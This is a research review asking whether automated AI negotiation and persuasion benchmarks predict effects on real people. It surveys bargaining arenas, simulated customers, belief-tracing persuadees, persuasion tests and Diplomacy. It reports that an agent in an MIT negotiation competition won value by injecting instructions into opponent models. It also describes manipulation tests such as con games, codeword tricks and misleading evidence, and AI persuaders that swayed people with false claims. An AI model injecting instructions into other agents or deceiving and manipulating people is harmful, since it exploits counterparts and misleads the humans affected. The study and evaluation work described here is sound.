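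In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled as human, £0.73 against £0.88. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each type, their opening offers gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Most of the earnings gap came from AI-labelled players getting smaller shares in the deals they joined, though they were also left out of the final deal slightly more often. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners. It was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as representing a person (£0.148 a round) as when they described it as acting for itself (£0.160).

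The loss may be larger in this study than in a two-party negotiation, because a person facing two opponents can favour one over the other. Even so, the study gives a reason to expect the same behaviour to produce lower results against people than in an arena, where researchers have not measured any prejudice against machines among the counterparts. The models' ranking could also change if some seem more machine-like than others.

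People's reactions to an AI negotiator don't always worsen its results. In the earlier experiments that Fu and colleagues review, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people reject unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little difference overall in how people treat human and algorithmic opponents. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers adjust their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they assume its offers are better informed. With those consumers, a model could get a better deal than a human who made the same opening offer.

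### Tactics that have been tried only on other models

Much of the newest evidence, including two large studies from 2026, involves no people. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models play buyer and seller against one another 15,000 times. Their tournament matches the description in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), which reported in December that Yale had some of the clearest answers yet to which AI system comes out ahead when two of them bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models and compared the results with a solution from game theory.

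Bergemann and colleagues identify tactics that somebody could try on people. The most successful model opened with extreme prices and then conceded gradually, which brought it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both counts. Bergemann and colleagues cite some support for part of this from human markets. In a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, more patient buyers got lower prices.

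Other winning tactics look much less likely to transfer. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a sale in which GPT-4o-mini offered $350 and the seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused and asked for $375. GPT-4o-mini then lowered its offer, when a human buyer would normally raise it, and still got a deal. The researchers expect that such moves would stall talks with a human seller. In an arena, they raise a model's score as much as sound tactics do.

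No published study appears to have several ranked language models negotiate with people in the same task. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe mixed evidence on whether negotiations between people, between models, and between people and models resemble each other. They suggest combining many model-against-model negotiations with a smaller sample that includes people, and using the smaller sample to correct the larger one.

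The simplest correction would lower each arena score by the average difference between results against models and results against people. In PieArena's multi-issue figures, that difference is about 14 points for GPT-5. Subtracting 14 points from all 13 models' scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but only because the calculation assumes that every model's score drops by the same amount against people. Checking that assumption would require human sessions with middle- and low-ranked models too.

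## Do models give way more easily than people do?

In most direct comparisons, models playing customers, sellers or targets of persuasion tend to cooperate more and resist less than real people, though some models are harder to sway than people. Arena researchers need to know which kind they are using, because a counterpart that gives way too easily can inflate every score and can also change which model ranks first.

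### Why a model may be a soft counterpart

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable also rewards them for staying engaged, and that their training data contain few examples of someone stalling, losing interest and disappearing. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Chen's experiments varied the model and the prompt but not the training.

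Models also tend to close deals, as GPT-4o did in the chip-trading game run by Qian and colleagues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models often made concessions without getting enough in return, even though they knew what the other side wanted and described those preferences accurately. Sellers gave way more than buyers overall, but this can reverse. When Shah and colleagues varied each side's bargaining power and described the house and its market, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano usually settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay.

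A counterpart can also make a test easier by revealing too much, as when several of Shah and colleagues' sellers disclosed their lowest price. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in customer-service tests, where a simulated customer gives its phone number before the agent asks, so the agent gets credit for a task without having to collect the information.

Finally, a model has nothing of its own to gain or lose. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, the simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its assigned goal, whereas a real customer may decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble.

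Some weaknesses of models have no close human equivalent. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. One of the agents that claimed the most value used injected instructions, a tactic that works on models but not on people.

### How softness changes scores and rankings

Suppose models A, B and C would get 50%, 45% and 40% of the available value when negotiating with people. A counterpart that gives each of them 10 percentage points more would inflate all three scores but leave the ranking unchanged.

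Now suppose the counterpart gives up 5 percentage points each time the other side repeats a demand, although repetition wouldn't sway a person. If A repeats a demand once, B three times and C never, they take 55%, 60% and 40%, and B now ranks first because it repeated itself the most.

Cross-play prevents only the inflation, because its shares always average 50%. Soft counterparts still favour whichever model exploits them best.

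### Real people, simulated people and invented people

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared how easily people and a language model give way in an experiment on environmental behaviour. They recruited about 1,200 American adults and kept 1,129 after exclusions. The model played simulated versions of these 1,129 people, using their real profiles, and another 1,200 people with invented profiles.

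Everyone answered questions about climate change and plastic use, either read a persuasive text or chatted with a persuasive chatbot for up to five rounds, and then answered the questions again. The table shows the average changes in their answers on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted for starting answers.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated versions of them | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to behave more sustainably | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
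| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Support for climate policy | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Self-reported behaviour | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

The people barely shifted, while both groups of simulations shifted clearly. Real profiles reduced the exaggeration on the first three outcomes but didn't remove it. The last row is odd because a short chat can't change how someone has already behaved. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models gave socially desirable answers.

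The size of the exaggeration also varied. The simulated versions of real people changed their intentions about 16 times as much as the people did, but their support for climate policy only about 3.5 times as much, so dividing every simulated effect by the same number would not give the human effects.

The study is less informative about whether simulations rank persuasion strategies correctly. Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated interactions to choose the four most promising of seven strategies, but almost none of the four had a detectable effect on real people. Simulated and human results were often weakly or negatively correlated across the strategies. However, a correlation over four strategies is very unreliable, and when people hardly respond to any of the strategies, there is little ranking to predict.

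In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) also found larger changes of belief than in human baselines, using 1,080 political persuasion dialogues between models with assigned personalities.

### A simulated persuadee with an explicit belief state

If a plainly prompted model is a poor substitute for a person, researchers could build a better substitute. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues first recorded how people change their minds during a conversation. GPT-5 argued with participants about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

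The researchers then built a simulated persuadee that stores its beliefs as numbers. Each claim has a small network of related beliefs, such as "short-form feeds reduce attention span", with probabilities for how they affect one another and the main claim. When a message arrives, the simulator works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It notes which beliefs each argument bears on, how strongly it supports or opposes the persuader's side, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
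2. A formula updates the beliefs. Some simulated persuadees respond only to logic, others only to emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

For an argument in favour of a belief, the second step multiplies the odds that the belief is true by:

1 + force × direction

An argument's force depends on its relevance and on whether its style suits the particular persuadee. Its direction ranges from 0 if it is neutral to 1 if it is fully supportive. An opposing argument divides the odds instead of multiplying them.

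In a made-up example, an argument about attention spans has a force of 0.5 and a direction of 0.8, which gives a factor of 1.4. If the persuadee was 50% sure that short videos harm attention, multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises that to 58%. Suppose someone who believes this has a 70% chance of agreeing with the main claim, and someone who doesn't has a 30% chance. Agreement with the main claim then rises from 50% to only about 53%. One good argument about a side issue moves this persuadee a little, as one might expect of a person.

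Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations with each type of persuadee, along with the belief ratings, and score how human the persuadee seemed. The belief-tracing simulator averaged 81.3 out of 100, and real people averaged 80.0. A model with a plain prompt averaged 64.7, and a model that had the belief network in its prompt but did no calculations averaged 64.2.

These scores depend on what GPT-5.4 rates as human-like. If its ratings reflect a mistaken picture of how people change their minds, a simulator that fits that picture will score well. A more direct test gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real people and compared the simulated final beliefs with the real ones. The average error was 0.143 for the belief-tracing simulator and 0.145 for each of the others. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result, since the gap is tiny and the test covered only one claim.

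Their clearest result is that the ranking of persuaders depends on the simulator. They tested five recent models and a script that just repeated "This proposition is true", or "false", followed by the claim. The script ranked second of six with the plainly prompted simulator, first with the simulator that had the network in its prompt, and last with the belief-tracing simulator. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the plainly prompted simulator at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the script moved it from 0.03 to 0.92.

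The belief-tracing simulator resists the script partly because it was built to respond to logic, emotion and authority, and a bare assertion contains little of these. The study also didn't test the six persuaders on people, so it can't show which ranking is right. But it would be very surprising if a script that repeats one sentence persuaded people better than nearly every leading model.

Smaller differences in style could also change how persuaders rank. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on which arguments change minds. Their agreement was only 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. In Moore and colleagues' data, people's views shifted less when the persuader stressed its own authority, and the same pattern appeared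 in 750 earlier debates. Both results are only correlations, but they suggest that a persuader that relies on its credentials could do well with models and badly with people.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Some of the largest comparisons with people come from customer-service tests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The service agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the easiest.

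Differences in the transcripts may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. The simulated customers also gave more details up front and complained less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

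The people in that study were playing a part, so they couldn't really lose interest. Chen's study avoids this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked for the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

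The simulated messages were only 0.09 steps too keen for customers who eventually bought, but 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 14% of these messages, compared with 25% for the real ones, and weighed up a purchase in 40%, compared with 22%. The comparison includes only points at which the real customer wrote back, so it misses an important form of resistance, which is not replying.

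After a sales pitch, simulated customers were considering a purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A test with simulated customers would therefore overrate agents that pitch hard.

### When models are harder to move than people

Agents sometimes do worse with simulated customers than with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On a moderately difficult group, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39% with Americans. Luck probably explains part of this, because the study sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task all five times will often do better on a repeat.

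Zhou and colleagues found that four models trained to imitate users also led to lower success rates than people did. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions, so the lower rates aren't good evidence that the models were realistically stubborn.

A small change of prompt can make a model harder to persuade. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that every model became more resistant when it judged the argument as an outside observer instead of playing the person. The direction of the argument can also matter. One of Moore and colleagues' prompted persuadees went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the vote, but a persuadee that began at 0.99 didn't move when GPT-5 argued the opposite.

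The strongest evidence against the idea that models generally give way more easily than people comes from *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person. When the models were given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction, though their predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

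The models changed their views more often than people did, but in smaller steps. In one group of 84 people studied by Moore and colleagues, about half barely changed their views and the rest changed them a lot. A simulator in which everyone shifts slightly could match the average human shift while misrepresenting nearly every individual. An arena that used it would favour persuaders that get small concessions from everyone over those that win a few people over completely.

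### Can researchers fix the counterpart?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be more difficult, but this has worked poorly so far. When Chen told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested, its average error fell to about a fifth. But it became too resistant when playing people who eventually bought, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviour became more human, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

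A prompt can make a simulated user more realistic when researchers know exactly what is wrong with it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users push back more when an assistant challenges their opinion, while one GPT simulator objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong. A prompt that limited what the simulator was supposed to know helped, but showing it real examples didn't. Two Claude simulators and another GPT simulator were closer to real users before any changes.

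Calibrating a simulator with human data is more promising. Pohl and colleagues' models needed people's real starting opinions, and failed when they had to generate them from traits such as age and personality. But a calibrated simulator may work only for the people and tasks in its data. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded at 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated customer could match both groups.

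Researchers could also use deliberately stubborn counterparts. Repeated requests can't push a program into a bad deal if it never accepts less than half of the total. But such a program would also hide real skill, because a model that could persuade people to accept 45% would get no credit for it. Stubborn counterparts are most useful alongside soft ones, to see whether the ranking of models changes. Zhou and colleagues caution that even agreement among several simulators is no substitute for testing with people.

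The remaining option is the one Vaccaro and Curhan suggest, correcting many simulated sessions with a few human ones. They describe a method for this called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (human result − simulated result for the same person)

Suppose a persuader moves 2,000 simulated people by an average of 12 points. It also moves 100 real people by an average of 3 points, while simulations of those same people move by 11. The simulations overstate the effect by 8 points, so the estimate for real people is 12 − 8 = 4 points. Even a badly biased simulator doesn't bias this estimate, as long as the 100 people are a fair sample of the population.

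How much this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If r is the correlation between people's results and their simulated ones, n human sessions combined with simulation are worth at most n / (1 − r²) human sessions alone. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 sessions are worth at most 133, and with 0.2, only 104. Current simulators predict individuals poorly, so the saving would probably be small.

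Correcting a ranking also requires sessions between people and every model. Testing 13 models with 100 people each would take 1,300 sessions. If that is too many, researchers could start with the models whose rank changes most between soft and stubborn counterparts.

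## Do persuasion tests agree with one another and with effects on people?

Some automated persuasion tests rely on a simulated persuadee's opinion, some ask a model to judge a piece of writing, and others count payments or codewords. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) found that such tests agree only weakly with one another.

### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

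The researchers adapted nine published tests and ran them on 15 models, from small models such as Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee and GPT-4o as the judge whenever a test needed one. They left out tournaments such as Werewolf, where scores depend on the other players.

| Test | What the model has to do | What raises its score |
|---|---|---|
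| *Rational persuasion* | | |
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a view on a social or political issue | The persuadee reports more support |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | The persuadee's stated intentions change |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | The judge prefers it to GPT-4's justification |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | A program trained on human judgements prefers the new version |
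| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | The judge rates the attempt as effective |
| *Manipulation* | | |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist | The persuadee hands over more money |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword | The persuadee says it and doesn't notice |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | The persuadee gives the false answer |
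| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-model debate | The other two models adopt it |

Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rank correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.25, and the highest was 0.73.

Chance can't explain much of the weak correlation between tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeatedly split each test's items into random halves and checked whether the models scored similarly on both. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, so the average correlation of 0.25 excludes it. If the other eight measured the same ability, even the least reliable pair would correlate at about 0.86. Correcting for unreliability raises the average only to 0.29.

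The choice of models matters more. The 95% confidence interval that accounts for it runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so the tests might agree somewhat better, or not at all, on a different fifteen models. Even 0.50 is below the 0.7 that researchers often expect from two measures of the same thing.

The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weak models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Some drop is normal when models are closer together. Five models is also a very small sample, and the tests might agree more on a different five. The interval around the frontier correlation (−0.16 to 0.19) accounts for the choice of test items but not for the choice of models. Still, frontier models are the ones regulators worry about, and the ranking of these five depended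 on which test was used.

Using the same persuadee and judge should, if anything, have made the tests agree more. Rankings can disagree even within a single test. Reduce Meat uses one persona who is easy to persuade and one who is hard to persuade, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.30.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation and refusals

The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three reliable manipulation tests had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational persuasion tests.

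The evidence for this split is only suggestive. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping eight tests, and after allowing for that, they found that a gap this large could easily have arisen by chance. They cite an earlier study by Zaman and colleagues that points the same way. It compared six models in six manipulation settings and found an average rank correlation of only 0.055.

The correlation of 0.56 between the rational tests Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat may reflect the models' capability rather than their persuasiveness. Dementaviciute and colleagues also gave the models a knowledge test and an instruction-following test and combined the results into a capability score. Subjective Opinion had a correlation of 0.90 with that score, higher than with any other persuasion test, so those two ordinary benchmarks would have ranked the models in nearly the same order. When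 the researchers controlled for capability, the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell to −0.01.

False Claim shows how a manipulation test can produce such a different order. The tested model gets a question together with a wrong answer to it. In a single paragraph, it has to make the wrong answer look true with misleading evidence, following one of eleven strategies, such as an appeal to authority. GPT-4.1 mini then reads the paragraph and answers the question. Each model writes 1,320 paragraphs, and its score is how often GPT-4.1 mini gives the false answer after reading one.

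Many models don't follow the instruction to support a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. Counting both open refusals and corrections, the share of paragraphs in which a model declined ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.81).

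When GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. But it argued for the false claim only 36% of the time, so if its corrections never misled the persuadee, its overall score would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that declined only 12% of the time and succeeded at the median rate would score 55% (0.88 × 0.63), ranking well above GPT-5.6 Sol despite being less persuasive when it argued for the false claim.

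Scoring only the paragraphs that support the false claim raises the test's average correlation with the other seven from −0.26 to 0.38, and the models that decline most then tend to do best. However, models may decline the most absurd claims and argue for the plausible ones, which would make their remaining attempts easier. The 91% is therefore not quite comparable with the score of a model that attempted nearly everything.

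Other tests have the same problem, though there the models refuse outright. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Leaving out refused and empty attempts across all the tests raises the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. This doesn't remove corrections like GPT-5.6 Sol's, so willingness probably accounts for more of the disagreement than that increase shows. A low score may therefore reflect a model's unwillingness to persuade, which matters a good deal when a developer uses the score as evidence of safety.

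### What models do to real people

Experiments with people give stronger evidence that models can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

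The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. None of them did better than the AI systems, which shifted attitudes by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's, and the canvassers' was 5.9 points smaller.

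Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write short messages and wait before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
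| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

When the AI replied at human speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The experiments therefore support a strong claim about how persuasive AI is compared with people in text chat, where nobody would normally slow it down, and a much weaker claim for conversations in which both sides get the same number of words. The software may also have held people back because, unlike real campaign staff, they couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply.

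The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. People part with a £1 windfall more easily than with their own savings, and the result may not hold for larger sums.

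A model has also out-persuaded other people whose pay depended on the result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Each question had two options, and the persuader, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong one.

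Claude was more persuasive than people were, whether arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers working alone got 70% right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, they got 82% right with Claude and 78% with a person. When a persuader argued for the wrong answer, they got 55% right with Claude and 62% with a person.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, did less well. It had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, though it misled people more often than they did. This comparison is less direct because Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek in a later study and compared it with the human persuaders from the first. But the result suggests that models differ in how well they persuade people, and a ranking could in principle predict those differences.

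### Why people give way

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it delivers. Slowing and shortening its messages cut the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People mostly could not tell which claims were false.

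In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, however, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of attitude. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest association with changes of attitude.

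The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since a message can contain many claims without naming a source for any of them. Neither study isolated the effect of the number of claims or of the strategy. For example, a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems to be changing their mind.

A model playing the person being persuaded may not respond to the same things as a real person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that new content and assertive language swayed people more than they swayed models, while models responded more to formatting and to how closely a reply stuck to the topic. A persuader could therefore score higher in an automated test by adding headings and lists that do little to persuade people.

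People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described an AI's position as fixed, so they apparently saw little point in trying to change it.

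In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, being labeled as an AI was a disadvantage. People's reluctance to argue with an AI helps it change their opinions, but doesn't make them generous when they are dividing money. An arena that leaves out people's beliefs about machines could therefore understate a model's persuasiveness and overstate its bargaining results.

Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the label matters. The label clearly isn't necessary for persuasion, since PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an effect whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't label their persuaders, though some people may have guessed they were talking to an AI when a 294-word reply arrived within a second. Long, fast messages may also give people less chance to think of objections,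 whoever they believe is writing.

### Has anyone checked an automated test against people?

No published study appears to have ranked the same models both on an automated persuasion test and by their effects on people. Researchers have instead checked parts of the tests.

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (Dementaviciute and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 automated methods and finds that designers compared only some of them with human judgements. It reports strong agreement with people for methods that score arguments and mixed agreement for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Dementaviciute and colleagues' own judge in the Rationale test matched 77% of human verdicts on which of two justifications was more persuasive.

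For *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), three researchers labelled messages by whether the model was trying to persuade, and an automated evaluator agreed with them 84% of the time. This is good evidence that the evaluator can identify persuasion attempts, but it doesn't show whether those attempts would change anyone's mind.

Debate rankings depend on how the debates are scored. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared two ways of scoring 192 debates on British politics among 13 people and nine versions of language models. When people judged which contributions were more persuasive, all nine models ranked above all 13 humans. When software applied formal rules of debate to decide who had won logically, the models ranked much lower. A persuasion test could therefore agree with one of these standards but not the other, and neither standard measures whether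 anyone's beliefs changed.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. In this study, counting tactics in transcripts was therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring effects on people. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards. Results also differed between countries and between conversations about policy, finance and health.

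Validating a ranking is difficult because the ranking by human effects may itself change with the setting. Chen and colleagues have some of the best data on this. In their second experiment, four models argued against people's existing views on immigration or the minimum wage. Averaged across the whole experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, and the order was the same for both issues. The differences between adjacent models were small enough to be due to chance, but on the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the difference between Claude and Grok was too large to attribute to chance.

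The models' order changed with the instructions, however. Half the conversations used a plain request to persuade, and half used an instruction to rely on information. The table shows by how many percentage points each model raised the share of people who took its side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
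| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 went from first to last with the information prompt. These estimates have standard errors of roughly two to five points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the older GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment. If a few lines of instructions can change the results this much, a test could at most predict how persuasive GPT-5 is with a given prompt.

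Researchers could start by running automated tests on these eight combinations of model and prompt. With only eight, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be convincing, so adding the models from the first experiment would help.

Tests of open argument may predict political persuasion better than con games do, but the evidence is only a rough hint. Claude models performed best in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 the most consistently persuasive. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. The comparison is loose because these are different versions of Claude. One possible explanation for the pattern is that Claude seldom objects to arguing a side. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, it declined to take a side in just one conversation.

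### How long the effects last

The automated tests all end with the conversation or the piece of writing, so they can't show whether a change lasts. Many experiments with people end there too. An early exception was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as before.

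The effect on donations didn't last. About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision.

Some of the change in belief may fade before the conversation ends. Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs message by message, and those who shifted most typically moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. A test that stopped after the first or second message would have recorded a larger effect than one that ran to the end.

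People can also learn to distrust a particular persuader. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about four by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had seen Claude argue for a wrong answer when they were confident of the right one, they followed its advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. People may be slower to notice false claims on political questions, since they seldom know the right answer beforehand, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims barely affected whether people felt their partner had made things up.

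A campaign could try to offset the fading of persuasive effects by talking to people repeatedly. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeat conversations between their main experiments and the follow-up would sustain the effect, and they list this as a question for future work.

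## What does Diplomacy show about carrying game skill over to human opponents?

Researchers have tested the same Diplomacy agents against both programs and people, a comparison still missing for persuasion tests. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres.

Each turn of Diplomacy begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Players then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. Every unit is equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore spend much of the game asking each other for help. Promises are not binding, so a player who has promised support can attack instead.

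If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common rule gives each player this score:

score = (own centres)² / (sum of all players' squared centres)

If four survivors hold 12, 8, 8 and 6 centres, the leader scores 12²/(12² + 8² + 8² + 6²), or 47%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. In the "no-press" variant, players can't send messages, so they can signal only through their moves.

### Why self-play training isn't enough

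Many of the strongest game programs learned through self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this training doesn't require human opponents. Every finite game of this type has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including people the program has never played. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who randomly picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Suitable self-play methods approach an equilibrium strategy given enough computing power.

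The guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. Suppose two players, Red and Blue, secretly write down how many of 100 points they want. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Self-play could settle on Red asking for 90 and Blue for 10. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, because asking for more would leave both with nothing. An agent that plays each colour half the time averages 50 points against copies of itself.

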